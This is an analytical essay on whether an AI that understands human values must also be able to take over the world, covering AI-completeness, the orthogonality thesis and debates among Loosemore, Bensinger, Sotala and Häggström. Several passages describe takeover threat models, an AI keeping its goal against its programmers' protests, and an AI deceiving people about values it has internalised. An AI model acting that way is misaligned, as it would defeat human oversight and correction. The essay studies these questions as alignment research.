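# Is understanding human values "AI-complete"? Whether an AI could understand what people value without being able to take over the world

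## The claim, its premises and its converse

AI alignment is research on giving AI systems goals that fit what people want. A practical question in much of this research is whether somebody could build an AI that understands what people value but is too limited to take over the world. Such a system would be useful because developers could ask it what people would think of a plan, compare its answers with their own judgement, and switch it off if they did not like what they found. According to one line of thought in the field, no such system can exist, because anything clever enough to understand human values is also clever enough to do everything else, including the things that would make it dangerous. A problem is called "AI-complete" if solving it supposedly requires solving every other problem in artificial intelligence.

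### The argument in four premises

Writers on AI risk tend to defend one or two steps of this reasoning and assume the others, so a full statement of it has to be a reconstruction. It runs as follows:

Premise 1: Understanding human values requires general intelligence.

Premise 2: General intelligence is one ability that covers every cognitive task.

Premise 3: Programming AI, manipulating people and planning strategy are cognitive tasks.

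Premise 4: An AI that does these well enough can take over the world.

Conclusion: An AI that understands human values can take over the world.

"Understanding human values" means being able to tell what people want or would judge right, without necessarily wanting the same things. "General intelligence" is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of domains, as humans do. A "takeover" is gaining control over the world's future that humans cannot reverse. The conclusion is about whether an AI could take over, not whether it would try, so a "harmless" AI here is one that is unable to take over.

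Premises 2 and 3 have a long history. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) opens with a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Later writers named the start and end of this process. A *seed AI* is the initial system, whose makers intend it to improve its own design until it is far more capable. A *superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

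Good's machine can design machines because he defined it as a machine that can do everything. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* similarly defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average human, from composing ironic limericks to finding the best deal on Halloween costumes. Such a definition makes premises 2 and 3 almost automatic, since an AI that cannot program does not qualify. But premise 1 then becomes much harder to defend, because it now claims that understanding human values takes a machine that can do everything, which no definition can settle. If the definition requires only competence across a wide range of domains, premise 1 is easier to believe, but premise 2 becomes a bold hypothesis about which abilities occur together. An argument that uses this looser meaning in premise 1 and the strict one in premise 2 does not establish its conclusion.

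There is a second gap, between doing a task and doing it "well enough". Billions of people have general intelligence and a tolerable understanding of human values, and none of them can take over the world. So premises 1 to 3 imply, at most, that the AI can program, persuade and plan at some level. The usual way to fill the gap is the idea of a seed AI, a system that can do at least ordinary AI research and so may soon improve itself beyond that level. Premise 4 then has a fairly simple rationale. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that looks for historical analogies to superintelligence, gives a typical version. It argues that an agent that surpasses humans at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take control of crucial resources and institutions, much as humans came to dominate physically stronger animals. The comparison makes premise 4 plausible for a very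 large lead in ability, but it doesn't help much in deciding how large the lead must be.

The conclusion matters because it bears on whether an AI could understand our values and still be harmless, either for a period or by design. If the conclusion is true, the first AI whose judgement about values is worth having will already be one that its developers may be unable to stop. They would have to settle its goals beforehand, relying only on their own understanding. If the conclusion is false, they could first build a harmless AI that understands values and use it to check the goals of anything stronger. A harmless period is easier to hope for than a harmless design, because understanding might arrive a few years before the dangerous abilities even if every sufficiently advanced system ends up with both, while a design would have to keep them separate permanently.

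### The converse

The claim that an AI which understands human values can take over the world is easy to confuse with its converse, that an AI able to take over the world must understand human values. The claim is a reason for alarm about an AI that seems to do nothing more harmful than understand us, whereas people usually use the converse as reassurance that a machine powerful enough to be a threat would at least know what we meant.

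Neither implies the other, as three imaginary machines show.

| Machine | Understands human values | Able to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor: judges what people would want, can do little else | Yes | No |
| Strategist: good at everything | Yes | Yes |
| Saboteur: brilliant at weapons and computer intrusion, ignorant of what people value | No | Yes |

If counsellors and strategists are possible but saboteurs are not, then every machine able to take over understands human values, so the converse is true. The claim is false, because a counsellor understands human values but cannot take over. If strategists and saboteurs are possible but counsellors are not, the claim is true and the converse is false, because a saboteur can take over without understanding human values.

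Part of the confusion arises because premise 2 supports both the claim and its converse. If general intelligence covers every cognitive task, it covers judging what people want as well as programming and strategy. The claim also depends on premise 1, that *understanding* requires general intelligence, while the converse depends on a different premise, that *takeover* requires general intelligence. Someone who accepts premise 2 can move from the claim to its converse without noticing that this different premise needs its own argument.

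Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued for the converse in its contrapositive form, that an AI which didn't understand what people value couldn't take over the world. He was responding, in an online exchange, to a familiar cautionary tale in which programmers instruct an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that a machine too confused to see the difference between the instruction and that outcome would also fail to grasp that a million amps through its circuits would destroy it, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, and so would never have become powerful.

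Loosemore (2014) developed the point at length the following year in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which recalls an earlier quarrel between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise human happiness from pictures of smiling faces and, once it has the power, tiles the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. The computer scientist Bundy (2016) takes a related view in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, arguing that the machines to worry about are the dumb ones, which endanger individual people but not humanity.

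The best case for the converse is probably Loosemore's argument, which Sotala (2015) sets out in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* after long discussions with him. Before developers tell a machine to make humanity happy, they ask it to stack blocks, turn off the lights, write a sonnet and defend a line of the sonnet. Each request takes a good deal of knowledge about what the speaker intends. A system that could read "maximise human happiness" as an instruction to put people on dopamine drips would be ignoring so much context that it would have failed long before. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to put the red block on the green one. Sotala, who had argued on MIRI's side, accepted the criticism and called many of the standard thought experiments misleading.

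This is persuasive for an AI that earns its power by following open-ended instructions, but less so for the saboteur, whose developers might test it only on intrusion and weapons design. Even success with people may require less understanding than expected. Sotala reports a conversation with someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who had been socially successful and even charismatic while believing, until a rather late age, that people cried when hurt as a deliberate strategy to win sympathy. This is one secondhand anecdote, but it suggests that someone with a badly wrong model of what matters to others can still handle them well enough.

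### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger answered Loosemore in 2013 by granting most of the premise. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what we meant, quite possibly better than we do. To show that it might still not do what we meant, he imagined a man who wishes for a genie to fulfil his values and gets bad results. The man considers whether the genie is too stupid to understand him, is too weak to deliver, or hates him. He rules out all three and concludes that nothing can have gone wrong. He has missed the possibility that the genie knows what he meant and does not act on it.

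Knowing and caring need not be mysterious inner states here. Suppose an AI chooses between two plans for a town and predicts the effects of both perfectly. Plan A, the dopamine drip, would produce 100 units of pleasure, and one resident in a hundred would approve of it. Plan B, better clinics and parks, would produce 40 units, and ninety in a hundred would approve. If the AI ranks plans by pleasure, it picks A. If it ranks them by approval, it picks B. Its knowledge is the same in both cases, including the knowledge that the residents hate plan A. In the notation of decision theory, such an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

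EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P is the probability of each outcome given the action, and U is the score that the agent attaches to the outcome. What the AI knows about people goes into P. What it cares about is U. Better knowledge of human wishes improves P and leaves U where it was.

Bensinger argued that programmers may be unable to write a U that points at the knowledge, with an instruction such as "do what we mean", because the seed AI they write may be too simple to understand the instruction. They would then have to give it criteria, which would contain all their mistakes. The superintelligence that grows out of the seed may later see every one of those mistakes, but it will correct them only if the seed already contained a reason to. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist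 yet. Bensinger also thought that an AI might well learn to write good software, which is the dangerous skill, before it learned to judge human values, because the two skills are different and a seed AI needs only the first.

Bensinger therefore accepts the converse for a full superintelligence and doubts it for the seed. He and Loosemore disagree about whether the superintelligence would care, and Loosemore argues the point in his 2014 paper. Any competent AI, he points out, will know that its reasoning is fallible, because its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. So when the programmers protest that the dopamine drip results from a design error, it has every reason to believe them. For the scenario to continue, the AI has to reply "I don't care", which Loosemore regards as a fundamental contradiction in the design. He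 expects such an AI to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a safer system that weighs many soft constraints at once, as he thinks human minds do.

Anyone who takes the formula above seriously would naturally reply to Loosemore that they do not think there is a contradiction, and the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* contains this reply. The AI can agree that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, and it can revise any belief in light of their protests. But its goal is not a belief that it reached from evidence, so evidence that others dislike the goal does not refute it. Loosemore's argument about architecture is stronger. Bensinger wrote with hand-coded goals in mind, whereas developers now train large neural networks, which are closer to Loosemore's web of soft constraints than to a list of axioms. In a system like that, the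 line between P and U may be hard to find. Whether training on what people mean also produces a disposition to act on it is an empirical question, and the dispute resumed over GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

Sotala has changed his position in response to these considerations. He separates an *Indifference Thesis*, that an AI can do great harm merely by not caring about some of the things we care about, from a *Difficulty Thesis*, that getting an AI to care in the right way is very difficult. He thinks most people would accept that indifference is a danger. He has weakened the Difficulty Thesis, partly because learning algorithms had turned out to pick up complicated regularities of the world as a by-product of simple tasks, and now claims only that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He still worries that an AI that eventually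 works out human values may already have internalised different ones, and would then use its improved understanding to deceive us about them.

### One intelligence or two

A later form of the dispute concerns the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon reduce the standard case for existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. The first premise is about general intelligence, of the human kind but greater, while the second is about *instrumental*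 intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways of carrying out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess or Go program is like the soldier. To threaten humanity, it would have to step outside the game and notice, for instance, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it supposedly could have, about robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, dominating the world, and killing all humans to improve its chances. They also list thoughts it supposedly could not have, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. The line between the two groups looks arbitrary to them, because they see no reason why a system that can widen its view enough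 to have the first thoughts would be unable to have the second.

This argument also relies on premise 2. Müller and Cannon hold that general intelligence necessarily includes the capacity for ethical reflection, and they expect that reflection to affect what the system does. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligence would have this capacity. It is by definition better than humans in virtually all domains of interest, including ethical reasoning, so it can think any moral thought that we can. But he denies that it would change its goals as a result.

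This is because an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can judge a switch to preserving ecosystems only by how many paperclips would result. By that standard, switching is nearly always a bad idea. Häggström allows exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the new goal, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it complies. The first AI would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

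Häggström responds similarly to the point about the Go program's missing thoughts. He argues that an AI may be able to consider a proposition without accepting it, and that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods. One example is the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". If utility means Go games won, the sentence is false, all else being equal, and a clever program will reject it. If utility means the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the program may well see that the sentence is true, but it has no reason to care, since its goal is to win at Go. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental and that the two premises can use the same notion of it.

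Müller and Cannon acknowledge that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they want an argument for this, and they note that anyone who relies on it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. Häggström concedes that his reasoning would largely fail if three contested positions were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because his mechanism presupposes that an intelligent agent can hold a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

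Häggström seems to me to be right on the point that matters for validity, but he establishes only a possibility. Armstrong's defence of orthogonality has the same limit. He points out that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goal no efficient agent could ever exist, even if a well-equipped human society spent a million years trying to build one. That is hard to believe, but the practical lesson he draws is a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to writers who begin with this modest thesis about possible minds and end up overstating the chance of hostile AI. Arguments about possible minds cannot establish how often real training would produce a machine that knows what people value and does not care.

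Even the Tall Order would not guarantee a machine that cares about human values. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom in which the objective moral truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only the total of pleasure and suffering counts. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are a poor arrangement by that measure, so acting morally would lead the machine to kill people, even though it understood that they wanted to live.

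## What "AI-complete" means and what the label can prove

The disputes so far concern what a machine that understands human values would do with that understanding. A separate question is whether it would also have to be able to program, persuade and plan. One natural argument that it would is that understanding human values is AI-complete. The term comes from an analogy with a part of computer science where claims of this kind have been proved. If the analogy held for human values, it would establish premises 1 and 2 together, at least for tasks that humans can do, because anyone with a machine that answered questions about values could use it to solve every other problem too.

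### NP-completeness and the direction of a reduction

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. One example is whether a school can fit its exams into ten sessions so that no pupil has two at once. Checking a proposed timetable is easy, but finding one may mean searching through a huge number of arrangements. A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP (membership) and every problem in NP reduces to it. A *reduction* is a method for turning any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B, so that a solver of B also solves A. For NP-completeness, this method must run in polynomial time.

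The exam problem is NP-complete, so a fast way to solve it would give us a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. One such problem is whether a set of parcels will fit into three vans. We could use a fixed set of rules to translate the parcels into an exam problem, then solve that and read off the answer. Both steps would be fast, so the whole procedure would be too.

To show that a problem is hard, one has to reduce other hard problems to it, which means converting them into it. Converting the problem into a different one shows only that the different one is at least as hard. These two directions are easy to confuse. For example, doubling reduces to multiplication, because a machine that multiplies can double any number by multiplying it by 2. That doesn't show that a machine that doubles can multiply 7 by 9.

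### From slang to a definition

*Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery 1988), a report on the use of AI in international relations, credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining "AI-complete". In Mallery's account, a problem is AI-complete if it is as difficult as the central problem of AI, which is making computers as intelligent as people. He applies the term to understanding ordinary text. Erik Mueller's 1987 dissertation applied it to daydreaming and stated the supposed consequence, that whoever solved one AI problem could solve all the others. The 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, defined an AI-complete problem as one that is "just too hard". Its examples were human-level vision and a human-level ability to understand and speak a language. According to the entry, these looked like separate modules, but every attempt so far had failed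 because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need.

The evidence for this was a run of failures and the observation that these tasks draw on knowledge of almost everything, not a reduction. The *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* argued in 1992 that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. But knowing about everything is different from being able to do everything. A well-read person can follow a news report about a collapsed bridge without being able to design a bridge. LessWrong's *AI-complete*, an entry on a forum where people discuss AI alignment, says writers usually use the term to convey how difficult a problem seems, although some have tried to formalise it.

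Mallery did not take the label as a reason to wait for human-level AI. He expected a series of language systems, with people having to rewrite texts for each one, but less so as the systems improved. His own group's system, RELATUS, had already analysed more than a hundred pages written by people playing a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player chooses to cooperate with or betray the other), though it needed the English to be literal and explicit. The label applied to the full problem, and partial solutions could still be useful. A partial solution may also be enough for a machine whose judgement about values is worth consulting.

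The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried in 2012 to turn the label into a theory like that of NP-completeness. In place of the class NP he puts the problems that people can solve. He imagines a function, the *human oracle*, that takes a string of text or data, passes it to human minds and returns their answer as another string. In one version, HumanBest, the oracle can do whatever any human being can do. In another, HumanAverage, it returns the average decision of all human minds. An *AI problem* is any problem that the human oracle can solve. Writing A ≤ B for "A reduces to B in polynomial time", the two main definitions are:

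- A problem C is *AI-complete* if C is an AI problem and A ≤ C for every AI problem A.
- A problem H is *AI-hard* if C ≤ H for some AI-complete problem C, whether or not humans can solve H.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. He writes that the test is trivially an AI problem, because it measures human-like performance and the oracle by definition performs like a human. To reduce any other AI problem to the test, he uses the problem's input as the judge's question and its solution as the answer the judge expects. A machine must give that answer to pass, so any machine that passes has solved the problem.

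Once he has one complete problem, he can show that others are complete by reducing it to them. Question answering qualifies because a machine with human-level skill at it could supply the replies in a Turing Test. Understanding speech qualifies because text-to-speech software can turn any written question into a spoken one. Chess does not qualify because a standard board can't hold enough information to encode most questions.

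### What is proved and what is stipulated

*Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2013) again presents the result about the Turing Test as proved. The paper proves only that a judge can put any problem to the machine as a question, which takes little more than copying out the text. It stipulates that AI problems are the ones humans can solve and, in effect, that passing the test means giving the answer the oracle would give.

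What passing a Turing Test shows depends almost entirely on that second stipulation. A judge in an ordinary Turing Test is looking for a human, and most humans are bad at most specialised tasks. If the judge asks for a translation from Hungarian or the fault in a piece of code, a machine can reply that it has no idea and still seem human. So passing shows, at most, roughly the abilities of an ordinary person. If the judge instead insists on the best answer any human could give to every question, the "Turing Test" is only another name for doing whatever any human can do. That task is complete by definition, just as Good's ultraintelligent machine can design machines by definition.

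A real test also contains a limited number of questions, whereas a reduction needs the right answer to every possible question. Yampolskiy's discussion of question answering confuses the two. He says that the problem is AI-complete only if questions can refer back to earlier ones, since otherwise it could readily be solved by machines such as IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against human *Jeopardy!* champions. But his own reduction needs only one question for each problem, and a standalone question can ask for anything, including a proof or a poem. If the reduction works, answering standalone questions is also AI-complete. Watson had done well on quiz-show questions, but it had not solved that broader problem.

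The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a different objection to the test, Ned Block's "Blockhead" thought experiment, which many think shows that something could use words just as people do and still lack any intelligence. This objection matters less here because takeover depends on what a machine can do. A mindless machine that gave the best strategist's answer to every question would be about as dangerous as the strategist.

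Yampolskiy's one example of an AI-hard problem bears more directly on the claim that an AI that understands values could take over. He defines Programming as writing code that meets all the requirements of a description in ordinary language, including the unstated ones. Programming is AI-hard because the Turing Test reduces to it: one can answer each of the judge's remarks by requesting a program that responds as an average human would. It isn't AI-complete, because humans can't solve every programming assignment. His example of an assignment they aren't known to be able to solve is "Write a program to pass Turing Test".

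This reduction shows that a machine able to program anything could also answer a judge's questions about right and wrong. The claim depends on the converse, which the reduction gives no reason to believe. Yampolskiy's example is dated, now that people have built programs that converse well, but this point doesn't depend on it. Even a machine with every ability of the human oracle would program only as well as humans do, which isn't enough for the lead that premise 4 requires.

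### Can every problem become a question about values?

A judge in the Turing Test can ask whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, so a machine that reliably passes must be able to give passable answers to moral questions. Value questions therefore reduce to the Turing Test. As with the doubling machine, this means that a machine that passes can handle value questions, but it doesn't show what else a machine that handles value questions can do. To show that value questions are AI-complete, one must convert every other AI problem into a value question.

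Suppose a programmer wants to know whether a program written for a client meets the client's requirements. The programmer gives the code and the requirements to a machine that understands human values and asks, "Is it wrong to tell my client that this program is correct?" Assume that the client will rely on the statement, that nothing else is at stake, and that it would be wrong to tell her something false but not to tell her the truth. The right answer is then "yes" if the program contains an error and "no" if it doesn't. A machine that answered every such question correctly could therefore check any program against its requirements.

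The same trick works for any factual question, since "Is X true?" becomes "Is it wrong to tell my client that X?" It can also produce programs. Suppose at least one correct program is exactly 1,000 bits long. The programmer asks whether it would be wrong to tell the client that some correct program of that length begins with a 1. If not, the first bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The programmer then asks the same question about each later bit, keeping the bits already found, and has a working program after 1,000 questions. By this argument, value questions are at least as hard as programming.

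The reduction proves too much. No computer program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). So no AI that runs on a computer could correctly answer every question of the form "Is it wrong to tell my client that this program will eventually stop?" If understanding human values required answering all the client questions correctly, no machine could do it, and no human ever has. Mallery used the halting problem to warn against trusting AI systems in national defence. He added that only simple programs had been proved correct, and that the builders of large systems could only compare outputs with known results and hope that the pattern continued.

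Many people understand that they should not deceive their clients but have no idea whether a large program is correct. Such a person would answer the programmer's question by saying that telling a client the program is correct is wrong if you know of a fault and careless if you haven't tested it, but that telling her which tests it passed is fine. We can write the verdict on an action *a* as V(*a*, *f*), where *f* is the relevant facts and V is the standard that turns actions and facts into verdicts. This person understands V well but lacks part of *f*. The reduction succeeds only if understanding values includes knowing every fact that bears on applying them. Almost any fact can bear on some decision, so "understanding human values" would then mean knowing nearly everything, and the claim that it requires a machine with enormous abilities would be true by definition.

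The reduction also assumes that whether the speaker did something "wrong" depends on the facts, regardless of what the speaker could have known. Many people use the word differently. They would say that a programmer who tests thoroughly and reports in good faith does nothing wrong, even if a bug later turns up. In that sense of the word, we could learn from the answer how good the testing was, but not whether the program is correct.

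A defender of the label could fairly reply that V and *f* can't be separated so neatly. Someone who doesn't know that a payroll error can leave people unable to pay their rent has missed part of why the client's trust matters. Understanding values takes wide knowledge of people and what happens to them, which is a good reason to accept premise 1 in its looser sense. But a person can have this kind of knowledge without being able to check code.

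The person consulting the machine can also supply the missing facts. The programmer could ask, "Suppose the program gets one payslip in a thousand wrong. Would my client object to my calling it correct?" But if the plan under review comes from a much more capable AI, the developers may not know which facts to supply, and if they describe the plan misleadingly, the machine's verdict will be misleading too. That makes the machine less useful as a check on stronger systems, but its need for outside help with the facts gives little reason to think it can do everything itself.

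Even a successful reduction would not prove that an AI that understands human values could take over the world. In complexity theory, somebody has to convert a problem into a form the solver accepts and then interpret its answer. A machine that only answered "yes" or "no" to questions about wrongness could be a powerful tool for whoever asked it the thousand questions. To use this power itself, the machine would have to think of the questions, keep track of the answers and run the resulting program. A user could easily do all of that, so the machine's inability to do it would do little to prevent misuse.

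### The record of the label

The list of supposedly AI-complete problems grew long. Besides vision, speech and language understanding, Yampolskiy's strong candidates in 2012 included machine translation, working out which sense of a word a writer intends, commonsense planning, dreaming, foreign policy, and managing changes to the standard vocabularies of biomedicine. He cites Mallery for foreign policy, but Mallery's footnotes apply the term to language understanding. These tasks seem to have little in common except that they had resisted the methods of the time. Luis von Ahn and colleagues had made this criterion explicit in 2003, when they defined a hard AI problem partly by whether the AI community agrees it is hard, which means a problem loses the label once somebody solves it.

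Systems with few other abilities have solved several of the tasks, at least in their practical forms. On standard tests, programs trained on labelled photographs named the objects in new photographs about as accurately as people do. Dedicated speech recognisers took dictation, and dedicated translation programs became good enough for millions of people to use daily. None of these programs could plan a robbery or write software. If the claim was that useful performance on such tasks requires human-level intelligence, it was false.

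The usual defence, which has some merit, is that these systems solved only restricted versions of the problems. Naming the objects in a photograph falls well short of the Jargon File's "Vision Problem", which was to see as well as a human, including understanding what the people in the photograph are doing. Similarly, a translator who reads "she put the bat back in its box" has to know whether the scene is a cricket pavilion or an animal hospital. But the restricted versions were still useful, and people had expected even modest versions to require general intelligence.

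Open-ended language understanding, by contrast, came with large language models, which learn by predicting text on nearly every subject and can also translate, write programs and discuss moral problems. Gato, a single network that DeepMind presented in 2022, played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Defenders of the label can reasonably claim these cases as support. The Jargon File had observed that attempts to handle language as a separate module failed for lack of context, and the method that finally worked produced systems with an enormous amount of context and many other abilities.

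This is evidence that full language understanding takes broad knowledge, and that the easiest known way to build it also produces other skills. It is harder to say whether those skills come from understanding language or from the training material. The training text contained a great deal of source code, so it is not surprising that the models learned to program. A reduction would show that any system that understands language can program, regardless of its training material, and nobody has produced one.

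Formal completeness also implies much more than that abilities will tend to arrive together. If language understanding were AI-complete in Yampolskiy's sense, with HumanBest as the oracle, then anything that solved it could do whatever any human can do, with only modest extra computation for the conversion. So if a language model lacks some human ability, either it has not fully solved language or language was never AI-complete. A defender of the label can always choose the first answer, but then no task on the list counts as solved until all of them are, and the label gives no information about the order in which useful abilities will arrive. That order matters to anyone hoping for a period in which AI understands values and is still harmless.

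Even if understanding human values were proven AI-complete, there could still be a period when an AI understood them but couldn't take over the world, because the proof would apply to a perfect solution that covers every case. Mallery discusses Chapman's complexity-theory proof that planning for several goals at once is intractable in general. Mallery argues that people and governments can still plan because they rarely work from first principles and instead adapt plans that succeeded before, checking how the new situation differs from the old. An AI could similarly judge whether a plan fits human values by comparing it with cases that people have already judged, and refer unfamiliar cases to its developers.

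## What it means to understand human values

An AI that compares plans with cases people have already judged, and refers unfamiliar cases to its developers, understands human values in only a modest sense. Premise 1, that understanding human values requires general intelligence, may be true only of a more ambitious kind of understanding. So before testing the premise, we have to say what an AI must be able to do to count as understanding human values.

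### Three levels of understanding

Suppose the manager of a care home asks an AI to make the residents happy. The AI could understand the values behind this request at any of three levels:

Level 1, familiar cases: predicting the judgements that ordinary people make about situations they know.

Level 2, unfamiliar cases: judging well in new situations, including those with consequences that people have not thought through.

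Level 3, idealised values: working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer.

At level 1, the AI knows that families would be furious if the staff sedated all the residents to keep them content. It also knows that most residents enjoy visits from their grandchildren and that some would rather read the newspaper in peace. Developers can check this kind of understanding fairly easily by asking a few hundred people the same questions.

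For level 2, imagine a company sells a device that talks in the voice of a resident's dead husband. The resident, who has dementia, chats to it every evening and is much happier. Few people have a settled opinion about this. To judge the case well, the AI has to foresee that she may stop going down to dinner in case he calls, that the manager may cut the evening staff because the residents seem content, and that she will lose her husband a second time if the company goes bankrupt. It also has to decide how much each of these matters. Checking the AI's verdict takes longer, because the best judges would be people who have lived with such devices for several years.

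At level 3, the AI has to work out whether happiness that rests on a false belief is worth having, and whether the wishes the widow expressed before her dementia should override what she enjoys now. Thoughtful people disagree about both questions, and might still disagree if they knew all the facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed idealised values of this kind, combined across all of humanity, as the objective for a friendly AI. Nobody has a list of correct answers for level 3, and there may be no single right answer to each question.

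A question can move between levels. Sotala gives the example of property rights, which people had to redefine after the invention of the aeroplane. Whether a pilot trespasses by flying over a farm was once a level 2 question, and now almost anybody can answer it.

### Why the task looks hard

The best-known argument that human values are hard to pin down comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines a device called the Outcome Pump that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition still allows other disasters,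 because he also cares about her health, her peace of mind and whether the family dog survives. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The care home manager has the same problem. If she asks for smiles, she may get sedated residents, and if she then forbids drugs, she may get staff who punish anyone who frowns.

The story illustrates the *complexity of value*, the claim that even the shortest complete description of what people value is long. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string *x*. If *x* lists every judgement a person would make, K(*x*) is finite because a brain is finite, but Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect it to be small.

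This is a good argument against trying to write human values down by hand, but a poor argument that a machine needs general intelligence to learn them. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much there is to learn, not how intelligent the learner must be. A directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 33 million bits, yet a cheap memory chip can hold it. But a directory is useless for a number that isn't in it, and the Outcome Pump failed its owner on outcomes he had never thought to list. The harder problem is therefore generalizing from the cases a machine has seen to new ones.

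Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Magical Categories* (2008), as part of his argument with Bill Hibbard about whether an AI could learn what happiness is from smiling faces. He tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

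The photographs still left the network with a vast number of concepts that fit them. A 256 by 256 image whose pixels are each black or white can take N = 2<sup>65,536</sup> forms. A concept such as "contains a tank" sorts every possible image into those that fit and those that don't, so there are 2<sup>N</sup> possible concepts. Each new labelled photograph rules out half of the remaining concepts, so 2<sup>N−*n*</sup> still fit after *n* different photographs. Which of these the network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

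This argument applies to every concept and every learner. Children learn the word "dog" even though the ten dogs they might have met are far too few to rule out every wrong idea of what a dog is. So the number of possible concepts can't show by itself that values are especially hard to learn. Yudkowsky has a better argument, based on unfamiliar cases. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. An AI could study any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether switching off the machines would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case wouldn't affect how anyone labeled the pictures. Yudkowsky says that we would have to engage in "full-fledged moral arguments" to settle such cases.

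If he is right, an AI could be perfect at level 1 and still be no good at level 2. Records of residents enjoying their grandchildren's visits don't show what to think about a machine that imitates a dead husband. But the argument is weaker against an AI that learns from text than against one that learns from labelled pictures, because text contains moral arguments as well as verdicts. A language model has been trained on debates about Schiavo and about whether nurses should play along when a patient with dementia asks for her mother. It can try to apply the same reasons to the machine. Some new technologies will still raise considerations nobody has written about, and for those the AI will have to do some of the reasoning itself.

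As Sotala points out, almost no interesting concept can be defined in a short sentence or by a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. "Happiness" is hard to grasp in the same way as any other complicated concept that depends on context. A road that is busy for a village may be deserted for a city, and a system that can handle "busy" already has some of the abilities it needs to handle "happy". This partly supports premise 1, since it suggests that an AI will learn about values by learning about the world in general. It also removes a reason to expect an AI to learn about values last. An AI might learn what people mean by happiness at about the same time as it learns what they mean by rush hour, long before it can do everything else that humans can do.

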